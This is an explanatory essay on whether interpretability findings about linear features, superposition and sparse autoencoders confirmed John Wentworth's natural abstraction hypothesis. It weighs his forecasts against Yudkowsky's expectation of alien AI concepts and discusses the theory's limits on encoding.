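# Did the discovery of linear features in neural networks confirm the theory of natural abstractions?

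## Background: natural abstractions and linear features

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world has a small set of good high-level summaries, and that very different minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same set. These summaries would include everyday human concepts such as "tree" and "temperature". John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has developed the idea since about 2020. He and his collaborators have added definitions and theorems, and the whole body of work can be called "abstraction theory".

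Interpretability research, a separate field, studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers have reported that networks hold many concepts that people recognise, that such a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity, and that different networks hold similar concepts. These findings seem to fit abstraction theory. How well they fit depends on exactly what the theory claims and on what it means for a concept to be a direction.

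### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in April 2021, when he announced a project to test it, and divided it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can hold all the information relevant far away, whether in space, in time or along a chain of causes. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in daily thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

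A simple example is a box of gas whose molecules are treated as tiny balls that bounce off one another and off the walls without losing energy. A complete description gives three coordinates of position and three of velocity for every molecule, or roughly 10²³ numbers for a litre of air. Nearly all of these numbers soon become useless for prediction, because a tiny error in the direction of one ball grows with every collision. After a short while, the starting positions and velocities no longer help an observer work out where any molecule is. The total energy, the volume of the box and the number of molecules stay the same, however, and an observer who knows these three quantities can predict the pressure on the walls by the ideal gas law and gains nothing of practical use from the rest.

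This intuitively suggests convergence. If chaos destroys all information about the gas except three numbers, then any system that has to predict the gas from outside, whether a physicist or a neural network, must use those numbers or something equivalent. Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as a more mathematical one, and he hoped for theorems about which cognitive systems learn which abstractions in which environments. He acknowledged that nobody yet had the tools for a test. The tool he most wanted was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take in an environment and return its abstractions in a standard form, so that researchers could compare them with human concepts.

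His interest was practical. People value trees, cars and other people, and rarely arrangements of quantum states. If an AI system had learned the same high-level concepts, people could state what they want in terms the system already had.

### Universality and redundant information

Two years later, three other researchers reviewed this work in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), after checking their understanding with Wentworth in person. They argued that the hypothesis contains two claims that people sometimes conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, without specifying what an abstraction is mathematically. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are mathematical functions of redundant information, meaning information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system.

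The review illustrates both with a rotating gear, which has a rotational velocity, a temperature, a mass and an immense number of jiggling atoms. Under universality, different minds may track different properties of the gear, but they all draw on the same short list, which excludes the thermal motion of any particular atom. A mind that lacks an item on the list can learn it when the need arises, as a person who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples. The list is also roughly discrete. The claim is that actual minds track velocity and temperature themselves, although a mind could logically track only a blend of the two, such as velocity squared times temperature, and varying the exponents would produce a continuum of such blends. The class of minds covered includes humans and machine learning models, but its boundary is unclear. Wentworth's working guess at the time was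 "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures".

Redundancy, by contrast, is a property of the gear. An observer can work out the gear's rotational velocity from any small patch of metal by averaging the velocities of its atoms and allowing for the distance from the axle, but cannot work out a given atom's velocity from a distant patch. According to the review, Wentworth thinks most information in the universe is like the atom's velocity, because interactions are local and every step adds noise, so only information transmitted almost perfectly ends up in many places. Every natural abstraction should be a function of redundant information, but some redundant information, such as the blend of velocity and temperature, does not count as a natural abstraction. Wentworth told the reviewers that he was less confident in his specific formal definitions of redundancy than in most of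 the other claims.

Universality could be true even if the redundant information hypothesis is false, because humans and networks might share concepts for reasons unrelated to how many parts of the world carry the information. Finding the same concept in two networks therefore supports universality directly, but supports the redundant information hypothesis at most indirectly.

The current form of that mathematics centres on the natural latent. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) illustrates it with a gas at thermal equilibrium. Every well-separated chunk of the gas has the same temperature, so an observer can recover the temperature from any one chunk. Once the observer knows the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk give no further information about another. A variable with both properties is a natural latent over those chunks.

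### Features, directions and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, so a layer with 512 units produces an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors mean.

A feature, in most of this work, is a property of the input that the network represents. Vision models have features for curves and dog heads, and language models have features for grammatical number. The term is hard to define more strictly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), working mostly at the AI company Anthropic, considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not commit to one. While writing, they had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*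 (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Under this broader definition, what counts as a feature depends partly on what researchers choose to look for, and those choices may partly explain why the features they have found seem human-like.

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in activation space. When two features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their two directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty were two directions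 that add. Only the map from the strengths of the features to the activation vector has to be linear. The computation that detects a feature in the input can be arbitrarily complex and is almost certainly nonlinear.

The simplest tool for finding such a direction is the linear probe. A researcher collects inputs, labels them for some concept (such as whether a sentence is in the past tense), runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and checks the predictions on inputs she held back. If they are accurate, the concept can be calculated linearly from that layer's activations, and the list of weights is a direction.

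*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe may separate the classes of a concept even when the concept has no consistent direction that a researcher could use to manipulate the network. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three phenomena that are all called linearity. The first is that probes can read a concept from the activations. The second is steering, in which researchers change a model's output by pushing its activations along a direction. The third is that the activation vector as a whole is a sum of such directions. Evidence that a probe can read a concept is by far the easiest of the three to collect, and it is also the weakest.

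The linear representation hypothesis, which generalises from cases like these, is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of a network's features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak form but that the strong form was speculative, because even if researchers had confirmed many directions, much of the network could still work in some other way.

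Neither form implies that people can understand the directions. Smith gives the example of a loop counter in a computer program. A network could devote a direction to such a variable, and a researcher who looked only at inputs and outputs would struggle to interpret it. The claim that the directions represent human-recognisable concepts is a further assumption, and the one that matters most to human-compatibility. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) divides the hypothesis another way, describing it as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations they treat as the same.

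### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often cannot interpret a network one neuron at a time, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

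Superposition is one explanation. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear slightly active as well.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, because rare features seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. If the five directions are spread evenly, 72 degrees apart, a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on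 each of the other two. A unit that subtracts 0.31 and replaces any negative result with zero removes all four false readings and keeps 0.69 of the true one. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carried over to full-sized networks. A feature also does not have to be a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates superposition so that one feature can occupy a small subspace of two or more dimensions.

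A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small second network, which researchers train on recorded activations of the network they want to study. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a list of strengths, most of them zero and none negative, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one from a learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that dictionary entry. Training penalises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and it also penalises the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of this kind on a layer of 512 neurons, with 8 billion recorded data points and between 512 and 131,072 entries. Researchers call an entry in the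 dictionary a latent of the SAE. Despite the shared word, nothing in the definition makes it a natural latent.

For example, suppose the activation vector is (1.25, 2.20, 0.75), the offset is zero, and the dictionary has five entries: the three axes, a direction for French text and a direction for questions. The input is a question in French, and the SAE rebuilds the vector from two active entries.

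| Dictionary entry | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| Question | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Each of the three axes | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (1.2, 2.2, 0.8) |

The rebuilt vector is off by 0.05 in two places, a squared error of 0.005. The three axes could have rebuilt the vector perfectly, with strengths of 1.25, 2.20 and 0.75, but those strengths add up to 4.2, while the strengths for French and question add up to 3. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of strength, the total loss is 0.305 for French and question and 0.42 for the axes, so training favours French and question even though the axes fit the vector better. The sparse description therefore depends partly on an assumption that researchers build into the method, that only a few features are active at a time.

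The example also shows interference. Measuring how far the vector extends along the question direction would give 1.92, nearly twice the right strength, because the French direction overlaps with the question direction. The encoder has to correct for these overlaps. They are unavoidable in three dimensions once the dictionary has more than three entries, but they can be much smaller in a space of many hundreds of dimensions.

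### What "vindicated" could mean

People who say linear features confirmed the theory of natural abstractions may have any of three questions in mind, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

The universality hypothesis concerns which information neural networks store and whether other networks and people store the same information. Probes and SAEs both provide evidence about this, since a researcher can read a concept from activations only if those activations carry information about it.

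A different question is how a network encodes the information. Imagine two networks that both represent the temperature of a gas. In one, the activations move further along a fixed direction as the gas heats up, while in the other they move around a circle and the angle gives the temperature. An observer could recover the temperature from either network, but a linear probe would read it accurately from the line and only roughly from the circle. The linear representation hypothesis is about encoding, whereas the definition of a natural latent involves probabilities and information, not directions.

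To count as a natural latent, the stored variable must also meet the theory's mathematical conditions. Temperature is a natural latent because of how it relates separate chunks of gas. To show the same for a feature in a network, a researcher would have to specify the parts of the system, check that each part alone is enough to recover the feature, and check that the feature accounts for everything the parts have in common. Training a probe or an SAE involves none of these steps. Given a suitable training task, a network could represent the velocity of one particular atom along a single direction, and a probe would find it, though no other part of the gas carries that information. Conversely, the network with the circle would contain a natural latent that has no direction of its own.

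## The case that the findings confirmed the theory

Few people have argued outright that linear features vindicated the theory of natural abstractions. More often, writers imply it by citing Wentworth's hypothesis and the interpretability results together as reasons for hope about alignment. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay, criticizes a "pervasive optimism" in the interpretability and AI safety communities. Its examples are the natural abstraction hypothesis, the universality hypothesis and the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that AI models are converging on similar representations of the world. A strong version of the case has to draw on Wentworth's own reasoning and forecasts, and on how he and David Lorell later used the findings.

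### Why prediction should lead to simple concepts

In the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers whether AI systems might end up aligned if the field carried on as it was, and discusses what it means for a system to have learned a concept. Suppose a computer simulates a forest molecule by molecule. The simulation can predict anything the forest will do, and every fact about trees is in it somewhere, but no single variable stands for "tree". Finding a tree would require a complicated rule that picks out the right molecules at each moment. Wentworth calls this link between concept and model the embedding of the concept. The embedding can be complicated even when the model predicts well.

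Wentworth noted in 2020 that trained networks had simple embeddings for concepts like "tree". The embedding could be the activation of a single neuron, the activation of a channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image), or a direction in the activations of a few neurons. This held across a fair variety of architectures and datasets, so he doubted that it depended on anything very special about the systems.

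His explanation was that networks have limited capacity. The simulated forest needs no summaries because it keeps track of everything. A network cannot do that, and for most purposes it does not need to. Noise wipes out nearly all the detail about a tree's molecules before it can reach a distant observer, much as collisions do in the box of gas. A network that stores the summary that survives can predict distant things using little of its capacity, and since every realistic network has limited capacity, many different networks should end up storing that summary. He proposed to test this convergence the following year in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021).

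Findings from the following years fit this reasoning well. Bricken and colleagues had a human judge rate their dictionary entries and the network's original neurons for interpretability, without knowing which was which. The dictionary entries scored much higher. *How are linear representations learned* (2026), a study of how concept directions form during training, reports a related pattern in macaques. The geometry of neural activity becomes steadily more "abstract" along the chain of brain areas that process vision. In this literature, "abstract" describes a layout that supports simple kinds of generalisation to new conditions. This evidence is valuable to a theory about very different minds because no engineer designed the macaque's visual system or chose its training data. The match is loose, however. The same paper notes that real networks seldom reach the perfect abstraction that simple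 theories predict, and that abstraction can fall as well as rise during training.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reported on a growing body of research in which AI models developed similar representations despite learning from different datasets, or even different types of data. In a few studies the similarity increased as the models became more capable, as one would expect if better prediction pushes every system towards the same summaries.

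Researchers found many variables inside language models that they could name, often using a tool as crude as a weighted sum to find them. The argument that this confirmed the theory is most persuasive when the result is compared with the alternatives. The models might have predicted text just as well with internals as opaque as the simulated forest, or with variables that were simple but meaningless to people, or with variables that differed completely from one network to the next. Someone who had accepted Wentworth's reasoning in 2020 would have been much less surprised by what researchers found than someone who thought concepts were peculiar to human brains.

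### The 70% and 85% forecasts

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth also estimated a "maybe" 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, would end up with a "simple embedding of human values". Trees were part of his evidence for this forecast, so later discoveries of directions for objects like trees do not by themselves fulfil it. Human values are a much harder case. Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. If a network's concept of a human contains a bundle of information that splits into components, human values might be one of them.

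His largest source of uncertainty was how to think about properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves. Another significant source was the possibility that natural abstraction was the wrong way to look at the subject altogether. Even if it was, he thought there was a reasonable chance that networks would have simple embeddings of human values, because they plainly had simple embeddings of many other complicated things. Part of the 70% therefore came from extending an observed trend, which someone who rejected abstraction theory could also have done.

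The 70% was also only one step in a longer argument. If networks did have a simple embedding of human values, Wentworth thought there was a 10–20% chance that further training would produce an AI system aligned with those values. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 7–14%, which agrees with his overall estimate of about 10% for the short term and half that for the long term. He therefore thought that networks would probably represent what people value, but that this alone was unlikely to make them safe.

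Wentworth later described the 70% differently. Another researcher's summary of the natural abstraction hypothesis had cited it as the probability of a simple embedding of human values. Wentworth replied in a comment that he believed the original claim was about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about. He wrote that the 70% was his probability that the hypothesis is true and that these inputs are natural abstractions, and that he would now assign at least 85%. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, partly because they can differ widely between cultures.

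In the summary, liberty is the test case for this distinction. People everywhere may be able to recognise the concept and argue about it, while disagreeing over how much liberty to trade for other goods. The concept is an input to human values, and the trade-off is part of the values themselves.

The summary had reported the 2020 wording accurately. Wentworth's comment replaced a claim about values with a weaker claim about their inputs, so the move from 70% to 85% does not show how much more confident he had become in any single claim. But he now thought it at least 85% likely that two claims were both true, one of them the natural abstraction hypothesis, so he was giving the hypothesis itself at least that probability, or odds of more than five to one.

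The exchange took place after Wentworth announced his testing project in April 2021. As evidence, the participants cited CLIP, which matches images with captions, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wentworth therefore seems to have raised the figure before researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models. Directions for objects, languages or grammatical number have little bearing on the original claim, but they support the revised one, since human concerns are about these kinds of things.

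In the same comment, Wentworth described limits to convergence. An AI system might use concepts unfamiliar to people, but he expected people to be able to learn them, at least until systems had enough hardware to handle abstractions too big for a human brain. He also discussed an awkward case for the theory, which is that image classifiers rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. He pointed out that many of these networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters all over an image, and he would expect that design to favour repeating patterns. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if a network's design can account for a failure to converge on human concepts, it might also account for some of the successes.

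### The expectation of alien concepts

A successful forecast earns more credit if informed people expected something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, expected AI to think in ways alien to people. On 5 June 2022, the year before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries, he posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote in it that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He also applied the point to GPT-3, which already existed. He thought that whatever lay behind its matrices of numbers was very likely "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see it.

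Yudkowsky's 2022 view that AI concepts would be alien now looks too strong as a description of language models. Researchers have translated much of what is inside these models into terms that people understand. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the alien part lies in what they have not translated, but the models would still contain a mixture of familiar and alien concepts, which he did not describe.

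In June 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and wrote that this difference accounted for most of the disagreements he knew of between them. He gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right about it. He argued that if natural abstraction failed badly, a faithful translation of human concepts into an AI system's internal terms would be impossible or too long to be practical, and people could not even give the system instructions that it would interpret as they meant them.

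He also said that interpretability in such a world would at best find weak correlations that did not generalise well. Ruling this out takes more than a working probe, because a probe that reads "past tense" correctly on held-back sentences from the same collection might still be tracking such a correlation. Evidence against the alien view has to come from readings that stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions, and from interventions that have the expected effect.

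Yudkowsky replied that he expected an AI system's concepts to align noticeably with human ones where the system is only predicting the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and much less on what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example was "easy to understand". Ease is not a feature of the environment, and an AI system that has nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which method solves them. In his view, human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) are both heavily reflective. He thought more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably make an AI system pursue a chosen goal, even when the system has the right concept. Wentworth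 doubted that they disagreed more on that point, because he did not expect ordinary training to do that either.

One reader of the exchange thought the reply was much milder than the 2022 list, and could not tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or was just being more careful in conversation. Either way, how much the findings support Wentworth depends on which of Yudkowsky's positions is the rival. Suppose someone gives natural abstractions and a rival view equal odds, and thinks that natural abstractions gave a 90% chance that researchers would find many simple, recognisable concepts. If the rival is the 2022 position, and it gave that outcome a 30% chance, her confidence in natural abstractions should rise from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the rival is the 2024 position, and it gave an 80% chance, her confidence should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. These percentages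 are invented, but any plausible choice gives the same ordering. Finding a direction for "tree" or "French text" is therefore good evidence against the 2022 position but very weak evidence against the 2024 one. To test Wentworth's view against Yudkowsky's later one, researchers would have to study concepts such as "easy to understand" or "helpful".

The findings do less to undermine other forms of pessimism. Some participants in these debates expect very powerful AI systems to converge on a way of modelling the world that differs from the human one. On this view, similarity between AI models is not reassuring, and only their similarity to people matters. Others worry that AI systems will have motives too alien to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses this concern in criticising a central argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone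 Dies*. A system could have an accurate concept of human welfare and still be indifferent to it. Wentworth's forecasts allow for this, since he gave alignment only a 10–20% chance even if the system had learned a simple embedding of human values.

### Established fact or open puzzle

The theory's developers use the interpretability findings most directly in a September 2025 paper on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell begin with a problem they associate with the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while having completely different internal structures, so two minds could predict equally well without sharing concepts. In practice, minds seem to share concepts anyway, and the paper gives three kinds of evidence for this.

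The evidence that people share abstractions is that language works at all. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Suppose an adult points to five objects and tells a child whether each one is a "cup". Five yes-or-no answers can single out the right meaning from at most 32 candidates. But there are 1,024 ways to choose which of just ten objects are cups, and a child's surroundings contain far more than ten objects. The child must therefore have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before hearing the word.

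Wentworth and Lorell cite interpretability research as evidence that AI systems converge with people. They write that present networks seem to contain huge amounts of structure that people can interpret, including apparent representations of human concepts. As evidence that AI systems converge with one another, they cite work on the Platonic representation hypothesis and the success of grafting and merging, in which researchers combine parts or weights of separately trained networks. They conclude that there is "ample empirical evidence" of a high degree of convergence, and that convergence is, at least to a large extent, the default outcome.

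This is close to a claim of confirmation, but only for convergence. In the next paragraph they say that the mathematical foundations for a robust guarantee of convergence are still missing, and the rest of the paper sets out to provide them. Their theorems give conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's. The interpretability findings help motivate this work by showing that convergence happens, but they do not show that it happens because the theorems' conditions hold.

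The theorems are also true whatever researchers find inside a network, because they are mathematical statements that if certain conditions hold, then translation is possible. Finding that two networks share a concept also doesn't show that anything guaranteed they would. Two networks that learned from similar text might share a concept even though a third could have predicted the text just as well without it.

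### A modest and an ambitious claim

The claim that the findings confirmed the theory has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that they confirmed convergence, meaning that networks that learn to predict come to hold many of the same concepts as one another and as people, often in a form that simple tools can read. The ambitious version is that they confirmed the mathematical theory, and that networks share these concepts because the concepts are natural latents.

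The modest version has a lot of support. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, concluded that studies supported a weak form of universality but not the strong form, in which the same core features and circuits (groups of connected units that compute with features) arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. If that is right, the convergence is real but is weaker evidence of what a very different mind would learn. The modest claim is therefore much safer for networks trained on human data than for the wide variety of minds Wentworth was considering.

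The most relevant evidence on the ambitious version comes from Wentworth's own attempt to apply the mathematics, and it is discouraging. In his 2024 update to *The Plan*, a series of posts on his research strategy, he described three to four months that he and Lorell spent in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor. The editor would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts better than other internal variables do, each edit should feel like a change to something a person would recognise in the picture. The editor did not work very well. Their results were about as good as those of an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits, but there they had hoped to move anything in the image in a natural way, and now they wanted to do things like move one person's head.

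This failure does not refute the theory, because Wentworth and Lorell deliberately took the easiest and crudest option at every stage. They later considered the project a mistake, mainly because they learned so little from it. But a working editor would have supported natural latents far more directly than any number of probes.

Wentworth also thinks most interpretability researchers study the wrong networks for this purpose. His theory concerns patterns in the physical world, such as trees and people, whereas a language model learns from text. A relationship between "human" and "dog" in a language model reveals something about how those words occur together, but what it implies about actual humans and dogs is a further, complicated question. An image generator trained on photographs is closer to the objects themselves. Another researcher objected that internet text is just as entangled with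 the structure of the universe, so findings about how networks learn should mostly carry over. That may be true of general questions about how networks work, but to show that a concept is a natural latent of the physical world, someone has to connect the variable in the network to separate parts of that world, and text makes this harder.

Wentworth was similarly reserved about the dictionary results in the same update. He called "sparse features" the cutting edge of interpretability and agreed that this pattern is common in the environment, but he thought they were "probably far from a complete catalogue" of the relevant types of pattern. He also thought the lack of a better account of those patterns was a major barrier to interpretability work.

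## What the theory had and had not predicted

Researchers had already found linear directions and human-like concepts in neural networks before Wentworth began his work on natural abstractions. A critic can therefore object that he and his collaborators were describing results they had already seen, and the dates support this objection for some of the findings. The theory also did not predict linearity, because its mathematics did not cover the format in which a mind stores its concepts.

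### Findings that came before the theory

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that taking the word vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This is the best-known early case of linear features, and it came about seven years before the natural abstraction hypothesis. Other early cases came from image generators. In April 2023 Beren Millidge argued in the blog post *DL models are secretly linear* that networks are almost completely linear inside. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, the version he posted for other alignment researchers, gives as its first piece of evidence old work on a model trained on photographs of celebrities. The model had natural directions for features such as sunglasses and long hair, and moving along one of them produced highly recognisable images.

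Evidence that networks share features is nearly as old. Around 2015, in *Convergent Learning*, Yixuan Li and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting weights. Some features appeared in several networks, and others in only one.

*GAN dissection* (2018), by David Bau and colleagues, examined whether generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, represent objects explicitly or only produce patterns of pixels. According to MIT Technology Review, the researchers turned groups of neurons on and off and observed what the network produced. One group represented trees, another grass, and others walls or doors, although nobody had specified how to sort pixels into objects.

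In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative. When Wentworth announced his testing project a year later, interpretability researchers already had their own universality hypothesis, and theirs came with a claim about how networks encode features.

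Wentworth credits Olah with an even earlier forecast. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he recalls that around 2014 or 2015 most people assumed neural networks were an inscrutable mess. Olah expected to find plenty of interpretable structure, and his pictures of what neurons respond to surprised many doubters. Wentworth expected the same. He says Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits changed his mind by convincing him that evolution produces a lot of structure people can understand. The forecast did well, but it relied on an analogy with biology, not on any theorem about abstraction.

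Abstraction theorists cited some of these findings as evidence for the theory. Wentworth discussed the tree units in image generators, and concepts like "tree" were part of his evidence for the 70% forecast in 2020. Researchers who reviewed the theory in 2023 also listed the tree units as evidence for natural abstractions, along with the human chess concepts found in the game-playing system AlphaZero.

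Anyone who has already counted these findings as evidence for the theory can't count them again as successful predictions. Suppose someone gives the theory even odds and then learns about the tree units, which she thinks are three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Her confidence should rise to 75%. If she later hears the tree units described as a confirmed prediction and updates a second time, she will reach 90% without having learned anything new.

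Word vectors do not seem to have shaped Wentworth's argument for his project. When he announced it, he argued from gases, gears, electronic circuits and a sled sliding down a hill, and he cited no interpretability findings. But he could not have predicted the linearity of word vectors in 2021, because it had been public for eight years. Only findings made after the theory took shape, such as the sparse dictionaries for language models, could count as predicted in the ordinary sense, and only if the theory implied them.

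### Information without a format

The 2023 reviewers thought the theory explained little about how information is encoded. All its results at the time used information theory, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. Their example was a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who needs the original.

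Multiplying prime numbers has a similar effect. The product of two very large primes determines both of them, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them with ordinary computers. If one network stored the primes and another stored only their product, the two would hold the same information in the information-theoretic sense, but an engineer would have no known practical way to read the primes from the second network.

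The universality hypothesis is meant to help with alignment. When people say that an AI system has learned the same concept as they have, they mean that translating between the two versions would be fairly easy. The reviewers doubted that anyone could even state such a claim using information theory alone. They noted that Olah's version of universality covers circuits as well as information. They allowed that most of the results might carry over to a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, but thought this could require a lot of new work and important changes.

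If the temperature of a gas is a natural latent, so is its cube, and so is an angle on a circle that encodes it, because each can be calculated from either of the others. A theorem that only identifies natural latents therefore could not have implied that a network would store temperature along a line.

Wentworth replied that he "totally" agreed with the objection, and that encoding had been his main topic over the previous month and would probably remain so in the near future. But he regarded some indifference to format as a strength. In answer to a separate objection, he argued that people can describe each local patch of the world in different ways without changing anything that matters for natural abstraction. That helps the theory apply to very different minds, but it also means that researchers need further assumptions to predict what the inside of one particular mind looks like.

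The reviewers found a similar gap in the claim that abstractions are small. Wentworth had described it as basically proven that our universe has low-dimensional summaries at long distances. The theorem he relied on shows that when information travels through a long chain of variables, further steps eventually lose almost none of it. But the theorem sets no limit on how much information remains, and it holds even for a chain that preserves everything. Wentworth conceded that he had been a bit overexcited. For a while he had assumed, from intuitions about physics, that few quantities would survive, and he now thought this was arguably not true in general. Low dimensionality was still a reasonable conjecture about the physical world.

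### The abandoned linear approximation

Linearity appears in Wentworth's early work, but not as a prediction about neural networks. His first attempt to calculate natural abstractions, *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), had the subtitle "Linear Approximation".

Wentworth needed an approximation because the exact calculation is impractical. The obvious way to work out what one part of a chair implies about a distant part is to list the probability of every combination of states, and 20 patches of wood with 10 possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations. He therefore began with a system in which every variable is a weighted sum of some neighbouring variables plus noise drawn from a bell curve. He thought this was a good model of a solid object whose parts push and pull on one another while heat jostles them.

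In such a system, the matrix of covariances between two regions shows how large a summary has to be. Suppose one region has three independent variables, a₁, a₂ and a₃, each with variance 1, and a distant region has two variables, b₁ and b₂. Let the covariances between the two regions be:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 4 |
| a₂ | 1 | 2 |
| a₃ | 3 | 6 |

The second column is twice the first, so the best prediction of b₂ is twice the best prediction of b₁, which is 2a₁ + a₂ + 3a₃. An observer can replace the three numbers with this one sum without losing any information that helps her predict the distant region. For larger matrices, a standard technique called singular value decomposition gives the number of sums she needs.

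Wentworth simulated a network of 50,000 variables on a flat surface, each linked only to near neighbours. He picked two distant regions, with 109 and 129 variables, and found that a summary of at most seven variables, and more probably three, held all the information in one region that was relevant to the other. The three largest singular values were roughly 599,000, 122 and 0.19. The fourth was about 0.001, which he attributed to rounding error.

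Wentworth then replaced the second region with another distant one. The summary of the first region was again tiny, and its two most important variables were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. As he enlarged a region, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary did not, so the method was not just picking out the boundary. These results agreed with abstractability. Since the summary hardly depended on which distant region he used, they also gave some support to the idea that different observers would arrive at the same summary. But they came from an artificial world whose structure he had chosen.

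Wentworth had hoped to move on from there to more realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. In his September 2021 update, he reported that this plan had run "straight into a brick wall". The obstacle was chaos, which he believed to be central to abstraction because it wipes out all information except the summary. A linear approximation describes only a small neighbourhood of a system's possible states, but a chaotic system leaves that neighbourhood, follows a long loop and eventually returns very close to where it started. The approximation misses the loop, so it cannot be used to tell whether the system is chaotic or which information the chaos will destroy.

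If an observer doubles a number between 0 and 1 ten times and knows the starting number to within a thousandth, she can still tell 0.3 from 0.4 at the end, because the results are near 307 and 410. If she instead keeps only the part after the decimal point after each doubling, her uncertainty grows until it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and she can no longer predict anything useful. Both rules double the gap between nearby numbers, so they look identical up close except at the points where the number wraps around. The wrapping makes the second rule chaotic, and it can't be seen from a small neighbourhood.

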